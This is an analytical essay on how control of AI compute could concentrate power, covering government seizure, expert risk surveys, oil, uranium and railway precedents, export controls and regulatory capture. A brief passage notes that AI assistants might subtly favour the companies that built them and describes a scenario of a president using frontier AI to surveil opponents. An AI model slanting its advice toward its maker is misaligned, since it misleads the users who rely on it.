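A company can't hide a large data centre or move it abroad if it falls out with its government. This makes a corporate seizure of political power harder, because the state can send in police, cut off electricity or arrest executives. The state can also easily take the hardware for itself.

To use private compute for its own ends, a government needs jurisdiction over the site, a capable model, people who can run it, and either a legal order or enough force to act without one. Seizing the data centre would provide the chips but not necessarily the model, which may belong to a tenant, or the engineers, who can resign or refuse to help. Their refusal would matter less if AI could operate the data centre itself. The government may not need to seize anything, since it can direct a company through contracts, regulation or threats.

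The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an early case of this kind of pressure. Officials tried to change the terms on which the company supplied AI and penalised it when it refused, but they did not take its model or compute. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that courts can protect a company from some forms of coercion, while the appeals court's decision leaves the Pentagon considerable freedom to choose its suppliers. Neither court decided whether the government could force a developer to provide a service.

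Some state authority over AI is widely accepted, even by developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse of that authority. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger oversight of AI companies can make a corporate takeover less likely but help officials attempt a takeover of their own. In one coup scenario in Forethought's report, a president moves all frontier development into a new agency on security grounds, keeps the best models for himself and uses them to win elections, monitor opponents and eventually dissolve the legislature. The agency would give him far more compute, but he would still have to defeat the courts, the legislature and his own officials. Their ability to resist would depend partly on whether they had AI of similar quality.

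### Governments that need their citizens less

Governments have a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because workers pay taxes and can strike. Forethought and 80,000 Hours argue that AI could weaken this incentive. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, it could neglect its citizens without losing much income, much as some oil-rich states can.

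Let a be the share of revenue that comes from AI, and assume that workers' taxes provide the rest. If a fraction f of workers stops working, revenue falls by

f × (1 − a)

A strike by a tenth of the workforce would cost the government 10% of its revenue if AI contributed none of that revenue, but only 1% if AI contributed 90% of it. The strike would also do less damage to the economy if AI could take over the strikers' jobs.

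American public finances are nowhere near that point. In 2024 the federal government raised about $4.9 trillion, more than four-fifths of it from taxes on personal income and payrolls. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate. Even all of that would be less than 1% of federal revenue in 2024.

Elections could limit this power, because citizens who no longer work could still vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. 80,000 Hours replies that AI might change the economy faster than election cycles allow voters to respond, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort their choices. Voting may therefore not always be enough, but voters who see their livelihoods disappearing would have an unusually strong motive to act.

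Anyone trying to stop a power grab would first have to understand what was happening, and Hadshar describes several ways AI could make that harder. Companies and officials may keep their most capable systems secret. Progress may be too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to depend on assistants that subtly favour the companies that made them, whether or not anybody intended it. Someone with superior models and plenty of compute could also run a separate persuasion campaign aimed at each legislator.

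Compute makes such campaigns cheaper to run at scale, but biased advice depends on control of the model. Rival developers provide some protection, because a person who distrusts one assistant can ask another. They provide less if they share an interest, such as avoiding a tax on AI. Hadshar considers these epistemic effects the least studied part of her argument, and doubts that they would produce extreme concentration without economic changes or a seizure of political power.

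### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate how harmful 24 risks from AI could be over a five-year period. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in a general question about their main concerns. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

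Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity if governments and companies carried on as usual, scoring 3.47 out of 5, 0.02 points below the top three. On average, experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval: 12.1% to 24.8%). The estimate fell to 11% in a scenario with practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

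The 18% figure covers a broader range of outcomes than an AI-enabled coup, so it is not the probability of one. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality. A catastrophe could mean the global collapse of democracy or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of annual world output. Two experts could therefore give the same answer while imagining very different events.

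The sample may also make the risk look larger than it is. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. Experts disagreed especially widely about the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation and a few other risks with no historical record. The survey is stronger evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously than it is for a probability close to 18%.

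Participants agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They rated infrastructure providers, which include the owners of compute, as only minimally vulnerable to most AI risks, and gave them comparatively little responsibility for preventing harm. Assigning them little responsibility makes more sense for secret loyalties, which developers would create, than for a refusal of service, which the owners of the chips can decide on.

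## What do oil and other strategic resources show about compute?

Governments and companies have used control of oil, uranium, railways and electricity to raise prices, exclude rivals and put pressure on other countries. Each attempt relied on particular conditions, such as a bottleneck that rivals couldn't avoid or a group of producers willing to hold back output. Compute meets only some of these conditions, so it makes sense to compare one mechanism at a time.

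### Standard Oil and the middle of the supply chain

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, and it came to dominate the American oil industry while owning very little oil in the ground. It bought refineries, including most of its competitors in Cleveland in 1872, and by about 1880 it refined roughly 90% of the country's oil. Thousands of small producers drilled for crude, but most had nobody else to sell it to.

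Standard Oil gained its dominance partly through rail rebates, which were secret discounts on published freight rates. The railways gave them in return for large, steady shipments. If one refiner pays $1 a barrel for freight and another pays 60 cents, the second can charge 30 cents less and still earn more on each barrel. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railways were also paying Standard to police the railways' cartel, which it did by dividing its shipments so that each railway received its agreed share.

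Independent producers tried to bypass the railways in 1879 by opening the Tidewater pipeline across Pennsylvania. Standard Oil built its own pipelines and bought shares in Tidewater, and in 1883 the two companies agreed to split the traffic, with Standard taking 88.5%. New oilfields hurt Standard more than the pipeline had. After drillers struck oil at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, new companies built refineries there, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 65% by the time the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Kerosene had become much cheaper during Standard's rise, so falling prices do not prove that a market is competitive.

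The closest equivalents to the railways in AI are the owners of packaging lines, data centres and grid connections. A cloud company that also develops models could charge rival developers more than it charges itself, much as the railways charged Standard Oil's competitors more. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the contracts are private. However, Anthropic rents from four companies, so it has more choice than a refiner served by only one railway had.

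### Output quotas and cheating

In October 1930 a driller discovered the huge East Texas oilfield, and by the next summer the local price had fallen from about $1 a barrel to less than 15 cents. Hundreds of companies were pumping from the same field, so none of them could raise the price by pumping less. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that also regulated oil, limited how much each well could produce. Many producers ignored the limits and smuggled out the excess, known as "hot oil". The governor sent in the National Guard in 1931, and Congress banned interstate shipments of hot oil in 1935. The limits then held for decades. In 1962 the commission let most Texas wells produce only about 27% of their rated capacity.

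The commission needed legal force because every member of a cartel can gain by cheating. Suppose N equal producers, with negligible costs, sell at the price P that earns the group the most. One more barrel then adds nothing to the group's revenue, because the slight fall in price on all the other barrels cancels out the sale. But the producer who sells the barrel bears only 1/N of that loss, so its own revenue rises by

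P × (1 − 1/N)

A producer that cheats keeps 80% of the price of an extra barrel when there are five producers, and 50% when there are two. Having fewer producers therefore weakens the temptation to cheat but doesn't remove it.

Five oil-exporting countries founded OPEC in 1960. It introduced quotas in 1982 but had no police or courts to enforce them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), found that members exceeded their quotas about 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia tried to make up for the others by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up and pumped more, and the price fell from about $30 a barrel to around $10 in 1986. Colgan concludes that OPEC is closer to a political club than a cartel. Others think this underrates Saudi Arabia, which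 can move prices on its own because it keeps wells in reserve.

### The 1973 embargo

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, Arab oil exporters cut production and banned sales to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The economist James Hamilton estimates in *Historical Oil Shocks* (2011) that Arab output fell by 4.4 million barrels a day, about 7.5% of world production. The official price of Gulf crude rose from $3.01 a barrel before the war to $11.65 in January 1974.

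These figures give a rough elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption changes when the price rises by 1%:

ln(0.925) / ln(11.65/3.01) ≈ −0.06

The estimate is crude because governments set the official price and worried buyers were stockpiling. But it shows that consumers could cut their oil use only a little within a few months.

The Arab exporters' ban on selling oil to particular countries largely failed. Oil companies sent Arab oil to permitted customers and other countries' oil to the embargoed ones, which spread the shortage among all importers. The exporters lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without securing the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

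The high price lasted much longer than the embargo, and importers adapted. In 1975 Congress set fuel standards that would roughly double the mileage of new cars within ten years. France committed to nuclear power, and oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985.

Like the 1973 oil embargo, the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China can be evaded through third countries, where Chinese companies can rent the banned chips. Yet the ban has hurt China more than the embargo hurt the United States, because the United States could buy oil from Venezuela or Nigeria, whereas China has no other foreign supplier of comparable chips.

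### The resource curse

The resource curse is the hypothesis that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and be less democratic than similar countries without them. Sachs and Warner (1995), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, found that countries whose resource exports were large relative to their economies at the start of the 1970s grew more slowly over the next two decades, possibly because oil income raises the value of the currency and makes a country's other exports too expensive. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), linked oil to authoritarian rule, partly because a government with oil income has less need to tax its people and so to answer to them.

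Critics object to the way these studies measured resources. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of oil, but the rest of the first economy produces $10 billion and the rest of the second produces $190 billion. Oil makes up half of the first economy and 5% of the second. A country ruined by war or bad government will therefore look dependent on oil even if oil caused none of its problems. *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (Brunnschweiler and Bulte, 2008) measured the resources in the ground instead and found no curse. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy appears only after about 1980, once governments had taken over the oil revenue that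 foreign companies used to collect.

If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is who collects the profit, and the host of a data centre collects less of it than the owner of an oilfield. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, point out that computing equipment accounts for most of the capital cost and is priced similarly worldwide, so cheap local energy adds little to profits. They estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking of host countries, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

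An oil company has to go where the oil is, but a developer can usually build its data centres elsewhere, so a host government is limited in how much it can charge. The resource curse is more likely where the state owns the chips as well as the land and can fund itself from AI income instead of taxes.

### The 1946 plans for uranium

In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium. It would own or lease the mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, while countries could operate safer reactors under licence. This would have made cheating easier to prove, because a uranium mine run by anyone else would break the rules whatever its purpose. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive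 lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. In his version, violators would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before controls began, and the United States would give them up only once the controls were working. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

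Uranium was also less scarce than American planners had thought. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had tried to buy up the known high-grade ore and expected the Soviets to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Enrichment plants have been easier to control than ore because they are expensive and difficult to build. By the same reasoning, a treaty on compute should start with the few factories that make advanced chips. The leading country would still have to accept limits before it knew whether its rivals would keep to theirs, which is the problem that defeated Baruch.

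### Consolidation after a bust

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style crash could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railways had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At the peak in the early 1870s, construction cost $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Once a company had laid its track, carrying another tonne cost it very little, so two companies on the same route could cut their rates until neither could pay its debts.

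When railway companies failed, their track remained, and anyone with cash could buy it cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt railways as the industry consolidated after the 1873 panic. Soon after 1900, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track. Something similar had happened earlier in Britain. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026) recounts that Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847, when the bubble burst. A few regional monopolies emerged, and Parliament responded by controlling their rates and requiring them to let other companies use their track.

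The AI boom is smaller relative to the economy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of GDP. A policy paper, *After the AI Crash* (2026), gives about $700 billion for the five hyperscalers. Fortune notes that, until recently, investors were reassured that these companies, unlike the railways, were paying for much of it out of profits. But in testimony to the Senate banking committee, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. They would have to borrow the rest or raise it from investors.

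In a crash, a hyperscaler with advertising or retail profits could take over a failed developer's staff, contracts and data centres. The chips would be a much worse bargain than railway track, because a line bought out of bankruptcy in 1875 could carry trains for decades, while a chip would be outdated within a few years. A newcomer that missed the sale would lose little on chips, since it could buy better ones later, but it would find the buildings and grid connections harder to replace. Princeton CITP is concerned that an AI bust would spread the benefits less widely than past busts did, although it suggests that research on open-weight models could survive a crash and be useful to everyone.

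American electric utilities merged before their crash. In the 1920s financiers such as Samuel Insull bought them through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. They stacked these holding companies in layers. If voting shares provide half of each company's capital, and half of those shares are enough to control it, an investor needs only a quarter of the capital in each layer. With three layers, the investor can control $1 billion of assets with about $16 million. By 1932 eight groups controlled 73% of the privately owned electricity industry.

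Each layer also had its own debts to pay, and Insull's group collapsed that year. Congress responded in 1935 with a law that confined most holding companies to a single connected system, and they had to sell much of what they owned over the next two decades. A bust can therefore lead to a break-up if voters blame the big companies for it.

### Gallium and built concentration

Geology decides where oil is, but Akimitsu shows that it explains much less about where the minerals used in AI hardware and power supplies are mined and refined. He compares each country's share of reserves (deposits worth extracting at current prices) with its shares of mining and refining. For every mineral with data on all three, mining is concentrated in fewer countries than reserves are, and refining is more concentrated still. The reserve and mining figures below are for 2025, and the refining figures are for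 2024.

| Mineral | China's share of reserves | Of mining | Of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Cobalt | 1.3% | under 2.4% | 79% |

Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is the extreme case, with China producing about 99% of the world's primary supply. Refineries recover it as a by-product of alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so it has no mines of its own. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. An investor who restarted production would risk being undercut again, so new plants may need a government to guarantee a buyer.

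China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that China also restricted exports of gallium extraction technology in July 2025, which makes it harder for other countries to start their own production. China suspended the sales ban for a year in November 2025, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension will now run until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to American military users are still forbidden. A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that the extension showed goodwill, but it lasts only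 two months, so China can soon threaten to restore the ban.

Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that losing access to it is a bigger risk to buyers than a higher price. They can protect themselves by stockpiling it. The world produced about 909 tonnes in 2025, which would occupy roughly 150 cubic metres, so a government could keep several years' supply in a warehouse.

Akimitsu argues that industrial policy can undo concentration created by people, but not concentration caused by geology. That is true in principle, but it gives little indication of how long the work would take. Producers can add gallium recovery to a working alumina refinery, but a competitor to ASML would have to reproduce decades of engineering and a network of specialist suppliers.

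### Export controls on chips and AI technology

The American rule restricting exports of advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. It applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. Related rules restrict sales of chipmaking machines, so China can't simply buy the equipment to make its own chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but says Chinese developers are finding ways to narrow the gap. The controls also give Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, much as high oil prices in 1974 made it worth drilling in the North Sea.

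On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the banned exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces or critical infrastructure. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters already have to register some transfers.

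Under the draft, a company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology abroad, but could still serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface. A provider can end that access at any time, but can't recall a copy of the model once it has left the country. The rules could therefore leave foreign customers more dependent on services that China can switch off. The rules will have a limited effect, however, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports.

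### How compute differs from oil

| Property | Oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Users burn it once | A chip works for years but loses value as better ones appear |
| Storage | Importers can keep months of supply in tanks | Buyers can stockpile chips, but an idle hour of computing is lost for good |
| Substitution | Other fuels and more efficient machines, mostly over years | Older chips in larger numbers, and more efficient software |
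| Producers | OPEC countries supply 32–40% of crude, and many others supply the rest | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and another packages about 90% of advanced AI chips |
| New supply | Weeks to months for a shale well, years for a large field | A year or two for a data centre, several years for a chip factory |
| Metering | Inspectors can measure what passes through ports and pipelines | Electricity use is measurable, but it doesn't reveal what the chips are doing |

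An embargo on new chips works slowly. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's compute and can get no more. If everyone else's stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, its share would fall to 3.6% after one year and 1.2% after two. Its old chips would still run, though, and better software would get more out of them. Cutting off cloud access takes effect at once and leaves the customer with none of the compute it rented. An oil embargo is in between, since importers can use their stocks for a few months. A country that fears American pressure thus has a strong reason to own chips, even somewhat outdated ones, instead of renting better ones.

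Standard Oil is the closest parallel to compute. It controlled refining and transport while other people owned the wells, and the AI supply chain is likewise most concentrated in the steps between raw materials and finished services. The 1973 oil embargo is a weaker parallel. It pushed buyers towards substitutes, but they could use other oil in the meantime and invest in well-understood alternatives. The most advanced chipmaking equipment is harder to replace, so an embargo on it can last longer before buyers develop substitutes.

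The comparison with oil fails where it depends on an owner being able to leave a fixed deposit in the ground. A producer that pumps less today can sell the same oil later at a higher price. The owner of an idle data centre can't sell the unused computing time later, and its chips age in the meantime, so the owner has much less reason to hold back supply.

### Are AI companies behaving like a cartel?

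There is no good public evidence that the companies supplying AI compute are a cartel. A cartel's members agree to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. Such an agreement is easier to reach when there are few companies, but that doesn't mean one exists. Akimitsu argues that a few large mineral producers acting separately can keep prices somewhat above the competitive level, but that they have to collude to get close to the monopoly price. A dominant chip supplier could charge high prices without a cartel because it has so little competition.

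The companies' behaviour looks more like competition than a cartel. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to West. Members of a cartel would be more likely to agree to limit new capacity. OpenAI has also cut prices to win business customers. None of this rules out a secret agreement on something narrower, such as wages or cloud discounts. Evidence of one would probably have to come from internal messages or contracts.

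Developers could also coordinate openly, for safety reasons. If they agreed among themselves to slow down, they would be restricting output whatever their motives, and might be breaking competition law. The legal speed limits that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed would avoid this problem because a government would set and enforce them, as Texas did with its oil quotas. The Texas commission justified its quotas as a way to prevent waste, and reckless pumping did damage oilfields, but the quotas also kept prices up for the companies that owned the wells.

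## Is the AI industry capturing its regulators?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Opposing sides in AI policy accuse each other of it. Some critics say large developers ask for strict safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Others say the same companies are stopping governments from passing any rules that would bind them. If either group is right, concentrated control of compute will be harder to limit, because the officials who could limit it would be protecting the companies that have it.

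### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The article is now closely identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it.

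One of Stigler's examples was the quota on American oil imports. By his figures, it cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, about $25 per American, but was worth only half as much to the industry. Few voters would spend a day studying oil quotas to save $25, but every refiner had a lot at stake. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries may face ten well-funded campaigns to replace him, and the many people who mildly object to each favour won't organise to save him.

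Stigler also explained that an industry might prefer rules to cash subsidies because any new company can claim a share of a subsidy, while rules can keep new companies out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines from 1938, had not let a single new company into the main long-distance market by the time he wrote. Industries also seek rules against substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed twice that if they served only one.

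His statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws sooner, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more money into a campaign for legislation, because fewer of its members can leave the others to pay. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a favourable decision by Δp, and the decision is worth V to an industry of N equal firms. A firm that pays for the whole campaign itself gains

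Δp × V / N

If V is $1 billion and Δp is five percentage points, each of five firms gains $10 million, so any one of them would pay for a $5 million campaign. With 500 firms, each would gain only $100,000, so the campaign would happen only if many of them agreed to share the cost. The small number of frontier developers therefore makes lobbying easier to finance, even without an agreement among them.

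### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily. Every rule benefits someone, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. To show capture, they require an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, and a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's. The industry must also have intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

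Much of the classic evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new federal regulator. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one lawyer expected.

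They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where industry makes rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. Stigler's followers tend to recommend deregulation as the cure for capture, but in corrosive cases that would give the industry what it wanted.

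Material capture, through donations, job offers or threats, often leaves records. Dependence on industry expertise is harder to detect, because an official may sincerely believe a company's engineers and have nobody else to ask. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies that have their own interests. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Blocked regulation is harder still to study, because it leaves no rule to examine and a bill can fail for many reasons besides lobbying.

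### What policy experts reported in 2024

The best-known study of these channels in AI is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

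| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Choose which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their compute | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or famous people | 7 |
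| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and events | 7 |

Donations came up in only four interviews. Academic capture is directly linked to compute, because universities seldom own enough hardware to study large models and may choose projects that suit the company lending it. One current or former congressional staff member said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else.

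Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried that it might. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and asked only about harmful influence. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply. People who agree on every fact about a law can still disagree about whether it is captured if they give different weight to goals such as safety and competition.

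*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger count. It lists 27 patterns of capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Among the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. That claim might be self-interested, but it might also be true of a particular rule, and making it is ordinary persuasion. Without evidence that it changed a policy for the worse, it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

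### Money and jobs since 2025

The newer companies have sharply increased their spending on federal lobbying. The figures below come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, and, for Meta, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

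| Who | Period in 2026 | Spending on federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 11 technology and AI companies, with their trade associations | January–March | $20m |
| Google | January–June | about $6.5m |
| Microsoft | January–June | about $5m |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53m |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22m |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9m |

Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). These sums are small for such companies. Six months of lobbying cost OpenAI about half an hour's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

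Far more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates, and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The donors were following the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily to resist strict oversight.

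The $180 million went to groups on opposing sides. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. One of these groups, Leading the Future, set out to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Stigler's theory works best when an industry agrees on what it wants, but AI developers disagree about state safety laws.

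People have also moved between AI companies and government. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's lead adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan joined him from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios left the AI company Scale AI to run the White House science office. In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI. Such moves create conflicts of interest, but governments need people who understand the technology. Proving capture would require evidence that an official's decisions differed from those of colleagues without such ties.

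### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. In October 2025 Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The argument holds even if the safety concerns are sincere. Conversable Economist (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even useful rules can reduce competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials that regulators require than small ones, and many small American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. In AI, a rule with a fixed cost adds to the fixed costs that already favour large developers.

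California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a good test of regulatory capture because Anthropic endorsed it. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, and companies below the compute threshold have none. These duties are the same whether or not a developer publishes its model's weights.

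The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes nearly all small developers. If an H100 runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax spent almost exactly that much on compute for all its research and development over 12 months.

Suppose full compliance costs $5 million a year, enough for a team of about 20. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The burden would be heaviest, relative to size, on a company that has just crossed the threshold, but it would still be small and would not fall on a start-up. A licensing system would be more dangerous for newcomers, because they would have to wait for approval before earning anything.

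SB 53 therefore does not meet the second part of the test for capture if the accusation is that it shuts out small rivals. The public has an interest in knowing about catastrophic risks, and there is little sign that the law sacrifices that interest to protect large companies. Its history suggests that large companies pushed for weaker rules. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 dropped those requirements. That could be weak corrosive capture, but the governor had also asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency.

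A narrower accusation is more plausible. One of the staff members Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little on compliance while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy when it endorsed SB 53. Its endorsement may have been sincere, but the company also had little to change. The rivals most affected by that strategy would be other large developers.

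### Blocking the states

The opposite accusation is that developers want to weaken or prevent rules that would bind them. The clearest test of this accusation is federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. Carpenter and Moss describe how, in the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. They also describe how pre-emption became a favourite tool of deregulation more generally.

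In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It had no threshold for size or compute, so it would have protected developers of every size.

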